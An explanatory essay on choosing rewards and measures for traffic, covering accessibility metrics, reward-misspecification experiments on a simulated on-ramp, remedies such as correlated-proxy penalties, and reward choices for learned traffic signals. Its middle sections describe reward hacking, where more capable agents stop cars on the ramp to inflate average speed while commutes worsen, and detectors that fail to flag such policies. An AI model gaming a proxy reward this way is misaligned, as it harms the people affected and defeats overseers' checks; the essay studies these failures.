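Aᵢ = Σⱼ Oⱼ f(cᵢⱼ)

Aᵢ is the accessibility of place *i*, Oⱼ is the number of opportunities, such as jobs, at place *j*, and cᵢⱼ is the time or cost of getting from *i* to *j*. The function *f* gives less weight to places that are harder to reach. In the simplest version, *f* is 1 for places within a set travel time and 0 for places beyond it, so Aᵢ is the number of jobs within, say, 30 minutes.

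Suppose a suburb can either widen a junction, which would make every trip quicker, or allow an office block, which would bring 8,000 jobs but delay traffic by a minute.

| Destination | Jobs | Minutes now | With wider junction | With new offices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Town centre | 20,000 | 15 | 14 | 16 |
| Business park | 30,000 | 28 | 26 | 29 |
| Next city | 50,000 | 36 | 33 | 37 |
| New offices | 8,000 | – | – | 10 |
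| **Jobs within 30 minutes** | | **50,000** | **50,000** | **58,000** |

The junction is the better choice for reducing delay, but it adds no jobs within 30 minutes' travel, while the offices add 8,000. This kind of conflict may be common. The state's 2018 advisory cites research on Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area to argue that making developers relieve delay can leave people with fewer destinations in reach.

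The 30-minute limit is arbitrary, though, and moving it to 35 minutes reverses the result. The wider junction would then bring the next city within range, giving access to 100,000 jobs, compared with 58,000 with the offices. A gradual weighting avoids this sudden jump. If *f* is e^(−0.05c), with *c* in minutes, the scores are about 25,100 now, 27,700 with the wider junction and 28,700 with the offices. The offices still score higher, but by much less, and the value of 0.05 is also a choice.

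Accessibility has advantages over both older measures. It rises when destinations move closer as well as when traffic speeds up, and it does not improve when people stay at home because they can't afford to go anywhere. Planners can also calculate it separately for people who drive, take the bus or walk.

But a total count of reachable jobs includes many that a resident is not qualified for, and doesn't account for how many other people want them. An average across a town can rise while people without cars lose access. Planners also have to predict travel times, and forecasts that leave out induced travel will overestimate the access a faster road provides. Accessibility doesn't include pollution either. A new freeway that lets people reach twice as many jobs scores well no matter how far they drive to reach them, so an agency with climate targets would still have to measure miles driven.

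## The on-ramp experiments: average speed against commute time

It is hard to isolate the effect of California's switch from measuring delay to measuring miles driven, because house prices, fuel costs and working habits were changing at the same time. Researchers who train simulated drivers can isolate the effect of a reward more easily, because they can change it and keep the rest of the simulation the same. Since 2022, several teams have done this on the same simulated road, a highway with an on-ramp.

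*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) uses the traffic simulator Flow to model the road and study how flawed rewards go wrong. Some cars follow a standard model of human driving. They go as fast as they can but slow down when they get too close to the car in front. A learned policy controls the others. It receives the position and speed of each car it controls, and of the cars directly ahead and behind, and sets how hard each controlled car accelerates or brakes.

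The true objective is a short average commute without much acceleration. The proxy replaces commute time with the average speed of all the cars. In ordinary traffic, the two measures are nearly interchangeable.

### How a stopped car raises the average

Suppose 40 cars are all travelling at 15 metres a second, or about 34 miles an hour. Then a car controlled by the learned policy stops on the ramp, and nine others queue behind it. The 30 cars on the highway no longer have to make room for merging traffic, so they speed up to 25. The average speed, which is the proxy, is now 30 × 25 ÷ 40, or 18.75. It has risen by a quarter even though the ten cars on the ramp never arrive.

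If every trip is 750 metres long, each took 50 seconds before the car stopped. The highway cars now take 30 seconds. After five minutes, the ten other cars have been on the road for 300 seconds, so the average across all the cars is 97.5 seconds and still rising. An analyst who counted only completed trips would get 30 seconds and conclude that commutes had improved.

A car that drops from 15 metres a second to zero lowers the average speed of 40 cars by 0.375 metres a second, however long it stands there, but the average commute time keeps rising without limit for as long as the car waits. The policy can also easily offset the lost speed, because the highway carries many more cars than the ramp. If one car in 40 stops, the other 39 only have to speed up from 15 to about 15.4 metres a second.

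Holding cars back can shorten the average commute. If the ten cars waited and then drove at 25 like everyone else, the average commute would be 30 seconds plus a quarter of their wait, which is less than the original 50 seconds if they wait less than 80 seconds. But the average speed stays at 18.75 however long they wait, so an agent that maximizes average speed has no reason to let them go.

### Nine proxies and three kinds of error

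Pan and colleagues built nine flawed proxies in four simulated settings and sorted them into three kinds. In *misweighting*, the proxy includes the right things in the wrong proportions. For example, if the public cares about commute time and carbon emissions, designers might penalize acceleration to limit emissions but set the penalty too low. In an *ontological* error, the proxy uses the wrong quantity to represent an idea, such as measuring congestion by average speed instead of commute time. In a *scope* error, the proxy covers only part of the relevant area or period. For example, a city that monitors speeds only on its highways may push congestion onto local streets.

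| Setting | Flaw in the proxy | Kind | True reward fell? | Suddenly? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for acceleration | Misweighting | No | No |
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for changing lanes | Misweighting | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed replaces commute time | Ontological | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed counts only near the merge | Scope | Yes | Yes |
| COVID-19 rules | Too small a penalty for illness | Misweighting | No | No |
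| COVID-19 rules | No political cost | Ontological | Yes | Yes |
| Atari game | Too little weight on smooth movement | Misweighting | No | No |
| Atari game | Penalty for shooting | Ontological | No | No |
| Insulin doses | Health risk replaces cost | Ontological | Yes | No |

Wrong weights did harm in one case out of four, and wrong quantities in three out of four. Nine cases are too few to establish a rule, but the harmless ones are informative. In the Atari game, Riverraid, the true reward was the score, which a player earns partly by shooting, and the proxy rewarded staying alive while shooting as little as possible. Larger agents did shoot less, but they flew better, survived longer and earned points by passing checkpoints. The proxy was wrong about what mattered and still led to higher scores. (Some agents instead found a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level, where nothing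 could shoot it down.)

### What more capable agents did

To find out when the harm appears, Pan and colleagues made their agents more capable in several ways. Mostly they enlarged the neural network that makes the decisions, giving it 100 to 10,000 times as many parameters. Larger networks generally earned more proxy reward and less true reward.

Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the highway traffic slightly, but networks beyond a certain size stopped their cars on the ramp. At that size, the proxy reward rose sharply and the true reward fell sharply. Pan and colleagues call this abrupt change a *phase transition*, by analogy with water freezing. Someone extrapolating from the smaller networks would not have expected it. Those networks were trained on the same flawed reward but had not found the policy that exploited it.

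The other tests each used one environment. In traffic, the researchers rounded the agent's chosen acceleration to coarser or finer steps. Finer control left the proxy about the same and lowered the true reward. In the COVID-19 simulation, more testing gave the agent more accurate information about infections, and the true reward again fell slightly with no clear gain in the proxy. In Riverraid, longer training with too little weight on smooth movement first raised the true reward and then lowered it, as Goodhart's law would predict. The table above still lists that proxy as harmless, probably because it records the results of increasing network size. So the count of five harmful proxies depends partly on how the researchers increased the agents' abilities.

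### Trying to detect a bad policy

A city that optimizes speed may not measure commute times at all, so Pan and colleagues tested whether a program could spot a harmful policy without seeing the true reward. They gave the program a trusted policy, which people had checked and found acceptable. At regular intervals, the program compared the actions that this policy and the one being tested would probably take in the same situation. Its suspicion score was either the average difference over the run or the range of the differences.

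The percentages below are the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen bad policy a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen good one. Random guessing would give 50%. Jensen–Shannon and Hellinger are two standard formulas for measuring how much two sets of probabilities differ.

| Flaw | Policies (bad ones) | Average Jensen–Shannon | Average Hellinger | Range of Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
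| Ramp: wrong weights | 10 (7) | 81.0% | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Ramp: speed only near the merge | 16 (9) | 74.6% | 74.6% | 57.1% |
| Ramp: speed replaces commute | 23 (7) | 52.7% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Narrowing highway: wrong weights | 12 (9) | 88.9% | 88.9% | 74.1% |
| COVID-19: no political cost | 13 (6) | 45.2% | 59.5% | 88.1% |

When the reward used average speed instead of commute time, the first detector ranked 59 of the 112 pairs correctly, barely better than chance. The third detector did better on this flaw but poorly on the ramp's scope error. Every detector scored below 60% on at least one flaw, and an engineer would have to choose a detector before knowing which flaw the reward had. With so few policies, though, ranking a few pairs differently would change these percentages considerably.

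### Keeping the agent close to human driving

Another approach is to stop the agent from wandering into situations where nobody has checked the proxy. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan begin with what makes a proxy reasonable in the first place. A designer who rewarded the exact opposite of the goal would get terrible results, but that would be a bad choice of reward from the start, and they don't want to call it reward hacking. That is why their definition of hacking requires the two rewards to be correlated under the base policy, here an imitation of human driving. If *P* is the proxy and *R* the true reward, the correlation is

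r = average of [(P − P̄)/σ_P × (R − R̄)/σ_R]

where P̄ and R̄ are the averages under the base policy and the σs are the standard deviations, which measure the usual spread. Any *r* above zero qualifies.

Average speed qualifies because when people drive normally, faster traffic goes with shorter commutes. Human drivers hardly ever park on a ramp, so parking there has almost no effect on *r*. The correlation depends on who is driving. Pan and colleagues had found a negative correlation between speed and commute reward on the ramp, but they calculated it from whole runs of agents in training.

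The main theorem limits how badly things can go. Let ΔP and ΔR be the gains in proxy and true reward over the base policy, each in standard deviations. Then

ΔR ≥ (1/r) × [ΔP − √((1 − r²)χ²)]

χ² (chi-squared) measures how differently the two policies spend their time. For each combination of situation and action, we square the change in its share of the time and divide by that combination's old share. Then we add up the results.

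Suppose *r* is 0.6 and the human-like base policy spends 1% of its time standing on the ramp. A new policy spends 10% of its time there and proportionally less on everything else. Then χ² is about 0.82, and the theorem guarantees a true gain only if the proxy has risen by more than 0.72 standard deviations. If the base policy spent only 0.1% of its time there, χ² would be 9.8 and the proxy would have to rise by more than 2.5 standard deviations. The theorem gives no guarantee if the new policy does something the base policy never does.

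The remedy, which follows from the formula, is for the agent to maximize the proxy minus a penalty proportional to √χ². A second neural network estimates the penalty by learning to distinguish the agent's driving from the base policy's. The more common penalty, which developers use when they train language models on human feedback, compares only the two policies' choices in each situation. Small differences in those choices can add up, so a car that brakes a little harder than a person would at every step can end up stopped.

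The researchers trained each version five times on the ramp and reported the median true reward. Scores closer to zero are better.

| Training | True reward, thousands |
|---|---|
| Proxy with no penalty | −57.38 |
| Human-like base policy | −2.28 |
| Penalty on situations only (χ²) | −2.18 |
| Penalty on actions only (the common kind) | −1.33 |
| Penalty on actions only (χ²) | −1.29 |
| Penalty on situations and actions (χ²) | −1.15 |
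| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 |

Without a penalty, the agent did 25 times worse than the drivers it started by imitating. The best penalty achieved 84% of the improvement possible from training on the true reward. On this road, simpler penalties on actions achieved 70 to 73%, so most of the benefit came from having a penalty that worked rather than from its exact form. The new penalty had a clearer advantage in the insulin and COVID-19 simulations, where penalties on actions improved little or not at all on the base policy. Penalizing situations alone may have done poorly on the ramp because the reward also depends on acceleration, which is an action.

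The size of the penalty mattered more. At half the best weight, the median run still scored −1.35, but results varied enormously. At a quarter, the median was −54.35, almost as bad as with no penalty. The researchers found the best weight by looking at the true reward, which a real-world designer would not have. A designer could instead use the largest weight the theory can require, which is about five times the best one. At that weight the agent scored −1.85, well short of the best result but still better than the human-like policy.

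### Later work on the same ramp

In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) address the missing true reward. Many possible true rewards have the same correlation with average speed, so their method trains the agent against whichever would give it the lowest score. For traffic, they assumed a correlation of only 0.3. This makes the penalty, relative to the proxy, more than three times as heavy as the maximum under the earlier theory.

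The researchers also found that the earlier method's second network had too little training, so agents still entered situations that the base policy never reached, where the theorem's guarantee does not hold. Training that network longer reduced the problem. The new method did better than the earlier one in the worst case and about as well on the true reward. But the researchers excluded runs with these unfamiliar situations from the scores and reported them separately, even though the worst surprises are likely in such situations.

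Designers can also ask people to compare outcomes. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) train an agent to maximize average speed, then pair its runs with runs of a human-like policy. A judge picks the better run in each pair. The method uses these choices to learn a correction to the reward, giving priority to lowering the worse run's score over raising the better run's. It then repeats the cycle with a newly trained agent.

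The repaired reward produced better driving than the human-like policy. Repair beat every rival method by a statistically significant margin at some stage in the other settings, but never in traffic, where early on it only matched a method that learned a reward from scratch. The approach is promising because a person would probably notice a car parked on a ramp, but the judgments in these experiments came from a program that looked up the true reward.

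In the newest study, *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026) gave a language model a description of a target reward and checked whether the reward it wrote ranked 500 simulated runs in the same order as the target. A score of 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. The model scored 1.00 when given a detailed description of one traffic target, the average speed of all vehicles, which was the proxy that had stranded cars in 2022.

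The other target combines speed, smooth driving and safe distances. On this target, the model scored 0.17 from the detailed description, and the researchers' own method, which also collects preferences between imagined outcomes, scored 0.20. With a more realistic description, their method scored −0.03 and simple prompting scored 0.27.

The speed part of this second target is better than a plain average because it squares each car's shortfall from a target speed:

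score = 1 − √(average squared shortfall) ÷ target speed

With a target of 25 metres a second, the 40 cars travelling at 15 score 0.60. If ten stop and the rest reach 25, the score falls to 0.50, so blocking the ramp with ten cars no longer raises it. But if one car stops and the other 39 speed up from 15 to 16, the score rises to 0.61. The stopped car also avoids the penalties for harsh acceleration and for following too closely.

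Engineers who design merging systems often measure what happens on the ramp. *Evaluating Scenario-based Decision-making for Interactive Autonomous Driving Using Rational Criteria* (2025), a survey of driving research, describes a reward that combines average speed with a penalty for the queue on the ramp. In the 40-car example, blocking the ramp raises average speed by 3.75 and creates a queue of ten. If speed has a weight of 1, the penalty must exceed 0.375 per queuing car for blocking to lower the total reward. At 0.3, blocking would still raise the reward, and the designer would have replaced an ontological error with a misweighting. *Z-Merge* (2025), a study of a merging system, reports average speed, queue length and the share of ramp cars that merge without crashing or stopping. A policy that parked its cars on the ramp would do badly on the last two measures.

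### How far the results reach

These simulations are small. In the version Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues describe, the policy controls ten accelerations for 300 steps. Nobody in the simulation can choose another ramp, leave earlier, take a bus or complain to the city, and there is no induced travel.

Pan and colleagues designed their nine proxies to be flawed, so five harmful ones out of nine is not an estimate of how often real rewards go wrong. For *Correlated Proxies*, the team adjusted the training settings partly to ensure that hacking would occur without a penalty. That is a sensible way to test a remedy, but it means the −57.38 is a possible outcome on this road and not evidence of a typical one. For traffic signals, average speed can work well as a reward.

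All these experiments had a true reward written down in advance, which the researchers used to discover the harm and, in some cases, to choose the penalty or simulate the judge. A road agency has no such number. Even in the simulations, researchers choose which reward to treat as true. For insulin doses, Pan and colleagues treated the patient's costs as the true objective and health risk as the flawed proxy, while *Correlated Proxies* treats health as the true objective and cost as the proxy. The simulated patient is the same in both, so an agent that keeps the patient healthy at great expense fails in the first study and succeeds in the second.

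## Choosing a reward for learned traffic signals

Average speed failed as a reward for cars merging from a ramp, but it performed best in a comparison of rewards for a traffic signal. In *Assessment of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning Traffic Signal Control*, Cabrejas Egea, Howell and colleagues (2020) simulated a four-armed junction in Greater Manchester, England, and trained agents that differed only in their reward.

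Four camera-based sensors monitor the real junction. In the simulation, the agent receives how full each monitored stretch of lane is, which these sensors could measure, and the current *stage*, a set of green lights that do not conflict. It receives both for the last 12 seconds, in steps of 0.6 seconds, so it can tell a growing queue from a shrinking one.

The agent chooses between a stage for the main road and a stage for the side roads. Choosing the current stage extends its green by 0.6 seconds, and the agent can do this indefinitely. If it chooses the other stage, an ordinary signal controller changes the lights and enforces minimum green times and safety gaps. These rules are separate from the reward, so even a badly chosen reward cannot make the agent show green to two crossing streams of traffic.

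### Why the reward is not travel time

Drivers care about their total travel time, but nobody knows it until they arrive, and by then the agent may have made a hundred more decisions. The Manchester agents used a discount factor of 0.8. If each decision extends a green, 100 decisions take one minute, and a reward delayed that long would count for 0.8¹⁰⁰ of its value, less than a billionth. Travel time also depends on every other junction along the way. Designers therefore reward something they can measure at each step.

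Queue length is a natural choice because adding it up over time gives the total waiting time. For example, eight cars queuing for ten seconds wait a total of 80 seconds. The other common rewards are also proxies for travel time, and each can mislead.

In the formulas below, *q* is the queue length in a lane, τ is the time a car has stood still since the last decision, *s* is the car's speed, *s*ₘ is its maximum allowed speed, δ is the length of a simulation step and *n* is the number of cars.

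| Reward | Formula | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Queue length | −Σq | A car costs the same after ten minutes' wait as after ten seconds |
| Waiting time | −Στ | Cars crawling through a jam do not count as waiting |
| Delay | −Σδ(1 − s/sₘ) | One driver losing a minute counts the same as 60 drivers losing a second |
| Change in delay | previous delay − current delay | A jam that gets no worse scores zero, like an empty road |
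| Throughput | cars that clear the junction | Cars left waiting cost nothing |
| Average speed | (1/n)Σ(s/sₘ) | Fast traffic on one road can hide stopped traffic on another |
| Pressure | −(Σq entering − Σq leaving) | Longer queues on the exits raise the score |

*Robustness of Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control under Incidents* (2025) gives the pressure formula for MPLight, a learned controller. When ten cars are queuing to enter the junction and two are queuing beyond it, the reward is −8. If the queue beyond the junction grows to ten, the reward rises to zero, even though eight more cars are stuck.

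A reward based on queue length can leave a driver on a quiet side street waiting indefinitely. Suppose the agent loses one point per queued car at each time step, with a discount factor of 0.8. Removing one car from the queue for good is then worth at most 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + … = 5 points. If stopping the main road would lose more than 5 points, the agent scores higher by keeping the car waiting. The 5 points don't increase with the driver's wait, so the car moves only when a gap appears on the main road or another car joins the side-street queue.

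### Testing the rewards in Manchester

Cabrejas Egea and colleagues trained ten agents with each reward, tested them on simulated half-hours of traffic and reported the best of the ten. The lightest traffic was 1,714 vehicles an hour. The middle level, 2,117, was about the junction's observed peak, and the highest, 2,400, was slightly more than the junction could serve. The table gives the average number of seconds each vehicle stood still.

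| Reward or rule | 1,714 an hour | 2,117 an hour | 2,400 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average speed × estimated demand | 6.13 | 8.22 | 14.33 |
| Average speed | 6.24 | 8.61 | 14.95 |
| Squared queue length | 6.35 | 8.56 | 16.22 |
| Delay | 6.79 | 9.23 | 15.84 |
| Change in delay | 8.27 | 13.48 | 22.54 |
| Waiting time | 6.64 | 11.88 | 26.27 |
| Change in waiting time | 7.15 | 16.59 | 29.21 |
| Throughput | 28.02 | 51.16 | 55.72 |
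| Longest queue first, no learning | 6.32 | 9.51 | 21.33 |
| Vehicle-actuated, no learning | 8.70 | 14.76 | 27.90 |

(Plain queue length is missing because its published figures are identical to those of another reward, which suggests a copying error.)

Speed multiplied by demand did best at every traffic level, though it was only slightly better than squared queues until the junction was overloaded. Surprisingly, in the heaviest traffic, agents rewarded for reducing waiting time, the quantity in the table, made drivers wait nearly twice as long as agents rewarded for speed. Cabrejas Egea and colleagues suggest that a speed reward also penalizes cars creeping forward in a jam, which a count of stopped time misses. A reward has to help the agent learn as well as define the goal, and in this case agents learned better from the proxy.

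The change in delay is an even clearer case, because in theory it sets the same goal as delay. Let D₀ be the delay in the step just finished and D₁, D₂ and so on the delays to come. The agent's return is

(D₀ − D₁) + γ(D₁ − D₂) + γ²(D₂ − D₃) + … = D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

The agent can no longer affect D₀, and the last bracket is the discounted total of future delay. An agent that learned perfectly would therefore reach the same policy under either reward. The gap in the table, 13.48 seconds versus 9.23 at the middle level, must come from how well the agents learned.

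If so, a different training method could easily change the order of the rewards, as it did in *Momentum Based Reward Design for Low Emission Traffic Signal Control* (2026). There, rewarding the change in waiting time gave the shortest average wait, 4.4 seconds, compared with 9.3 seconds for queue length and 320.1 seconds for waiting time itself. Seven earlier studies had also favoured rewards based on the change in delay, though these were among the worst in Manchester.

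Throughput probably did badly for a different reason. When a junction has spare capacity, almost every car gets through eventually, so the count over half an hour is nearly the same under good and bad timing. In the short run, switching the lights lowers the count because no cars clear the junction during the change, so a short-sighted agent has a reason to keep the busier road's light green.

Three of the four authors worked for Vivacity Labs, which made the junction's sensors. Measuring each vehicle's speed requires such sensors, while wire loops in the road are enough to measure queues, so the company had an interest in a speed-based reward winning. The formulas and figures are public, so other researchers can repeat the test. A more practical weakness is that the researchers chose the best of ten runs using the same test scores they reported. The table shows what each reward can achieve,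 but a city that trained one agent might get a much worse result.

The simulation also had no pedestrians. The real junction has a stage that serves only pedestrians, and the agents could not choose it.

### Average speed at a signal and on a ramp

Holding the side road on red is a signal agent's nearest equivalent to parking a car on the ramp. Suppose this lets 30 cars on the main road drive at 80% of the speed limit while five cars a minute join the side-road queue. After two minutes, ten cars are stopped and the average speed of all the cars is 60% of the limit. After ten minutes, 50 are stopped and the average is 30%. If normal switching gives an average of 55%, holding the red gives a higher average for only about the first three minutes.

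The queue in the ramp example stayed at ten cars, but the queue at the signal keeps growing, and each extra car lowers the reward. The ramp agent could also use one car to block others, while the signal agent only decides which road goes next.

This protection depends on counting the whole queue. If the sensors detected only the first 12 cars on the side road, the average would never fall below 57%, and a permanent red would score better than normal switching. The Manchester figures suggest that the signals rarely, if ever, held drivers at red like this in light traffic. The average wait was 6.13 seconds, and if even 1% of drivers had waited ten minutes, they alone would have added six seconds to it.

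### Max-pressure control

A signal can also respond to traffic without learning anything. *Max-pressure* control, which Al Asif, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Review of Max-Pressure Traffic Signal Control Algorithms*, trace to a 1992 method for routing data through radio networks, uses a fixed rule. For each movement through the junction, it subtracts the queues on the road ahead from the queue waiting to enter:

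w = x − Σrₚxₚ

Here *x* is the number of cars waiting to make the movement, xₚ is the number waiting for each movement at the next junction, and rₚ is the share of arriving cars that will join that queue. The controller multiplies each *w* by the rate at which cars can leave, adds up the results for each set of green lights and picks the set with the highest total.

Suppose 12 cars are waiting on the main road. On the road ahead, 12 more are waiting to go straight on and 4 are waiting to turn. Three-quarters of drivers go straight on there and the rest turn, so the main road's *w* is 12 − (0.75 × 12 + 0.25 × 4), or 2. On the side road, 7 cars are waiting and 1 is queuing ahead, so *w* is 6. If cars leave both roads at the same rate, the side road gets the green although its queue is shorter, because the main road's traffic would join longer queues ahead.

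In 2013 the engineer Pravin Varaiya proved that this rule has *maximum stability*. If any way of timing the signals can stop queues from growing without limit, max-pressure can too, and it does not need to know how much traffic is coming. The proof follows the sum of the squared queues. Moving a car from a queue of 7 to a queue of 1 changes the sum from 49 + 1 to 36 + 4, a fall of 10. Moving one from a queue of 12 to a queue of 10 lowers the sum by only 2. Serving the highest pressure therefore reduces the sum quickly. If *X* is the list of all queues and |X| is its overall size, the proof shows that

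average of [|X(t+1)|² − |X(t)|²] ≤ k − ε|X(t)|

for some positive constants *k* and ε. Once |X| is larger than k/ε, the right-hand side is negative and the queues tend to shrink.

The theorem assumes that queues take up no space, that each turning movement has its own queue, and that the shares of drivers turning each way never change. A real queue can back up through the previous junction, and then the guarantee no longer holds. The theorem also assumes that arrivals at the edge of the network follow a set pattern, so shorter queues don't attract more traffic.

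A stable controller can also be unfair, because queues can stay bounded while three cars on a side street wait a very long time. Some versions fix the order of the green lights and give each a minimum length, but Al Asif and colleagues report that versions free to choose any order usually have lower average delay. In 2022 Robbennolt and colleagues tried a compromise in which the controller chooses freely but cannot skip a movement for longer than a set time. In simulation, it caused less delay than a fixed order and fewer extreme waits than free choice.

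A version called Green-Pressure gives trucks and buses more weight than cars because they pollute more when they stop and start. In simulation, it cut both emissions and total travel time. But its designers warned that giving dirtier vehicles better service could encourage people to use them. A test with a fixed mix of vehicles would not detect this effect.

### Benchmarks and field trials

A learned signal can look impressive when compared with a poor alternative. *A Performative Control Approach to Day-to-Day Traffic Signal Retiming* (Jiang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reports that most city signals still follow fixed timings that engineers revise only every three to five years. *Actuated* signals, which extend a green while detectors register approaching cars, are harder to beat. Adaptive systems such as SCOOT, which retimes groups of British junctions as traffic changes, are harder still.

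In Manchester, the best agent cut waiting by 30% in light traffic and 49% in the heaviest traffic, compared with an actuated signal. But in light traffic, a rule that served the longest queue came within 0.2 seconds of the best agent. The researchers did not test SCOOT.

Other researchers compared learned signals with better-tuned baselines. *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* (2026) gave its agent the eight-phase layout of real American signals and compared it with optimized actuated control at one simulated junction. The agent reduced average delay by 11 to 32%, depending on the movement. *Adaptive Traffic Signal Control based on Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compared its learned signals with the coordinated timings that engineers had installed on a real road. In a simulation of that road, the learned signals improved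 westbound travel time by 24%. A gain in one direction can slow traffic in the other direction or on the side streets, so this figure alone is weak evidence about the whole road.

Max-pressure is a common benchmark too, but its results vary widely. In the *Momentum* study, it left an average queue of 58.1 vehicles, compared with 13.0 for the best learned controller. Al Asif and colleagues describe a 2022 controller that used reinforcement learning to adjust how max-pressure weighed queues and when it switched. In simulation, this controller cut total delay by about 44% compared with an earlier max-pressure method, while a version without learning cut it by about 10%.

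Field results are more modest. Al Asif and colleagues report a trial in which max-pressure control based on travel times cut travel times by 4% compared with optimized fixed timings. A related method that used delay data from navigation services generally reduced delay compared with fixed timings at seven junctions in India and Indonesia. Neither controller used reinforcement learning. Cabrejas Egea and colleagues say their system has since managed real traffic, but all their figures come from simulation.

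Learned signals still face two obstacles to wider use, according to *Systematic Analyses of Reinforcement Learning Controllers in Signalized Urban Corridors* (2026). They must handle traffic levels that were absent from their training, and engineers should not have to train a new one from scratch for every road network.

### Rewards that count people

Nearly all these rewards are based only on vehicles. Of 44 studies reviewed in *Human-Centric Traffic Signal Control for Equity* (2026), only two included other travellers, such as pedestrians, in the reward. One of the two combined six measures, including how long pedestrians waited.

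Counting people helps a full bus, as the level of service example showed, but a person waiting alone can still be left waiting a long time. One pedestrian who waits 100 seconds adds as much to the total as ten drivers who wait 10 seconds each. A designer who wants to prevent long waits can square each person's wait before adding. The pedestrian then adds 10,000 to the total, and the ten drivers together add 1,000. Squaring the total queue, as in Manchester, does not have this effect because it ignores how long each person has been waiting.

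Al Asif and colleagues describe a max-pressure controller for buses that counts passengers in the traffic waiting to enter a junction but not in the traffic on the road ahead. Fifty passengers are a good reason to give a bus the next green, but a full bus takes up no more of the road ahead than an empty one.

Adding goals to a reward also creates more chances to get the weights wrong. *Adaptive traffic signal control optimization using a novel road partition* (2026) gives waiting a weight of 0.7, speed 0.2 and fuel 0.1. The waiting penalty stops growing once the average wait reaches 200 seconds, so it is the same for an average wait of ten minutes as for one of 200 seconds. The fuel figure is divided by 50 millilitres in the text but by 100 in the formula, which makes the formula's penalty half as large for any amount up to 50.

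### Rewards learned from a language model's judgments

Designers can describe what they want and have a language model judge the results, instead of choosing weights. In *Balancing Multiple Objectives in Urban Traffic Control with Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Zhao, Cahill and Dusparic tried this at one simulated junction. A program turned short stretches of traffic into text, and the language model chose the better of two. It was instructed to reduce carbon emissions with little or no loss of throughput. A separate neural network learned a reward from these choices, and the signal agent trained on that reward.

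Each run used about 20,000 comparisons and cost 10 to 20 cents. The model gave no clear preference for 44% of the pairs, and the researchers discarded those. The resulting agent did better than agents rewarded for throughput or emissions alone. It did slightly worse than an agent rewarded for a weighted sum of the two, with emissions of about 65 grams of carbon dioxide a second against 60. But to find the weights, the researchers had to train agents with nine different settings and compare their behavior.

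The wording of the instructions had a large effect. With 1,400 vehicles an hour on each road, asking the model to prioritize the north–south road because of buses gave that road 58% of the throughput. Asking it to ensure high throughput there because of possible emergency vehicles gave it 77%. Even if every north–south vehicle got through, a 77% share would leave room for only about 420 vehicles an hour from the other road, and nearly 1,000 an hour would be left waiting. That may be right while an ambulance is passing, but it would be a bad way to run the junction all day.

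Zhao and colleagues publish an example description that lists the current green, traffic density, queues, the number of vehicles that got through and emissions, but not how long anyone had waited. A language model could not detect from such a description that somebody had waited ten minutes at a red light, even if it had learned that nobody should wait that long.

*C²T* (2026) uses a language model more cautiously. The model compares written descriptions of traffic before training starts, and the method then mixes the learned score with an ordinary signal reward. In both studies the language model evaluates outcomes, whereas in the latest on-ramp experiment a language model wrote the reward formula itself.

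### When drivers respond to the signals

In the Manchester simulation, the same number of cars arrived however long they had to wait, and Zhao and colleagues also kept the traffic flow fixed. Such tests can show that a controller handles a given amount of traffic better, but not that it has a long-run benefit, because on real roads shorter delays attract more driving.

Assuming a fixed number of trips is convenient, but *Transportation Network Analysis, Volume I* (2025), a textbook, warns that the assumption becomes hard to believe over 20 or 30 years, or when a project is big enough to change more than people's routes. A model in which demand responds can be more accurate but is harder to calibrate.

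Research on conventional signals has often left out new traffic as well. *Impacts of Traffic Operations Strategies on Passenger Vehicle Use* (Rodier, Handy and Boarnet, 2014) reviewed studies in which coordinating signals cut greenhouse gas emissions by 1 to 10%, but none allowed for induced travel. *Flow Improvements and Vehicle Emissions* (Noland and Quddus) describes a 2003 simulation in which coordinating signals initially cut pollution, but the cut quickly disappeared when vehicles were added to the road. The researchers chose how many vehicles to add, so the simulation did not predict how many would come.

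FHWA's *Travel and Emissions Impacts of Highway Operations Strategies* is more encouraging. In one model, better signal timing led to 3% more traffic. The extra traffic made travel times only 1.2% worse, so they were still better than before the timing changed. FHWA's estimate of how drivers would respond came from a travel model of Portland, Oregon, and left out people moving house or buying cars. Field data from Atlanta showed no discernible rise in driving more than a year after ramp signals and faster clearing of crashes began to save time. However, these improvements are different from better signal timing, and at several places the ramp signals had little effect on travel times.

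Jiang and colleagues went further and let the number of drivers change each day in response to the signals. They simulated 60 mornings in downtown Denver and adjusted the fixed timings of 28 signals after each morning. Drivers' expectations depended one-third on their latest trip and two-thirds on their earlier expectations. When the expected trip time fell by two minutes, the flexible part of demand rose by about 10.5%.

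After 50 days, the researchers tested each method's timings on the same traffic. Drivers waited 218.8 seconds per trip with the researchers' new method, 219.3 with a smoothed version of a formula from 1958, and 248.7 with the original timings. By day 60, 27 of the 28 junctions were graded A or B under the new method, but these grades are too high because the calculation divides delay by the number of vehicles entering plus the number leaving. This counts most vehicles twice and roughly halves the delay per vehicle.

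The method also adjusts to new traffic only after it appears. Each day it searches for timings that suit the current drivers, without accounting for how many more drivers those timings will attract, because the controller has no information about how demand responds. Jiang and colleagues therefore aim for timings that suit the traffic those timings produce, which may not be the best timings overall.

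Their objective is the total value of all trips minus the cost of making them, compared with alternatives such as taking a bus or staying at home. They set the value of a trip at twice the time it would take on an empty road. In the tests after day 50, delays were so long that the total was negative for every method at every level of traffic. A controller that did anticipate demand could have raised the total by slowing traffic enough to deter people from driving. A network with no cars would have scored zero, which is higher than any of the tested methods scored.

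## Which traffic failures are reward errors

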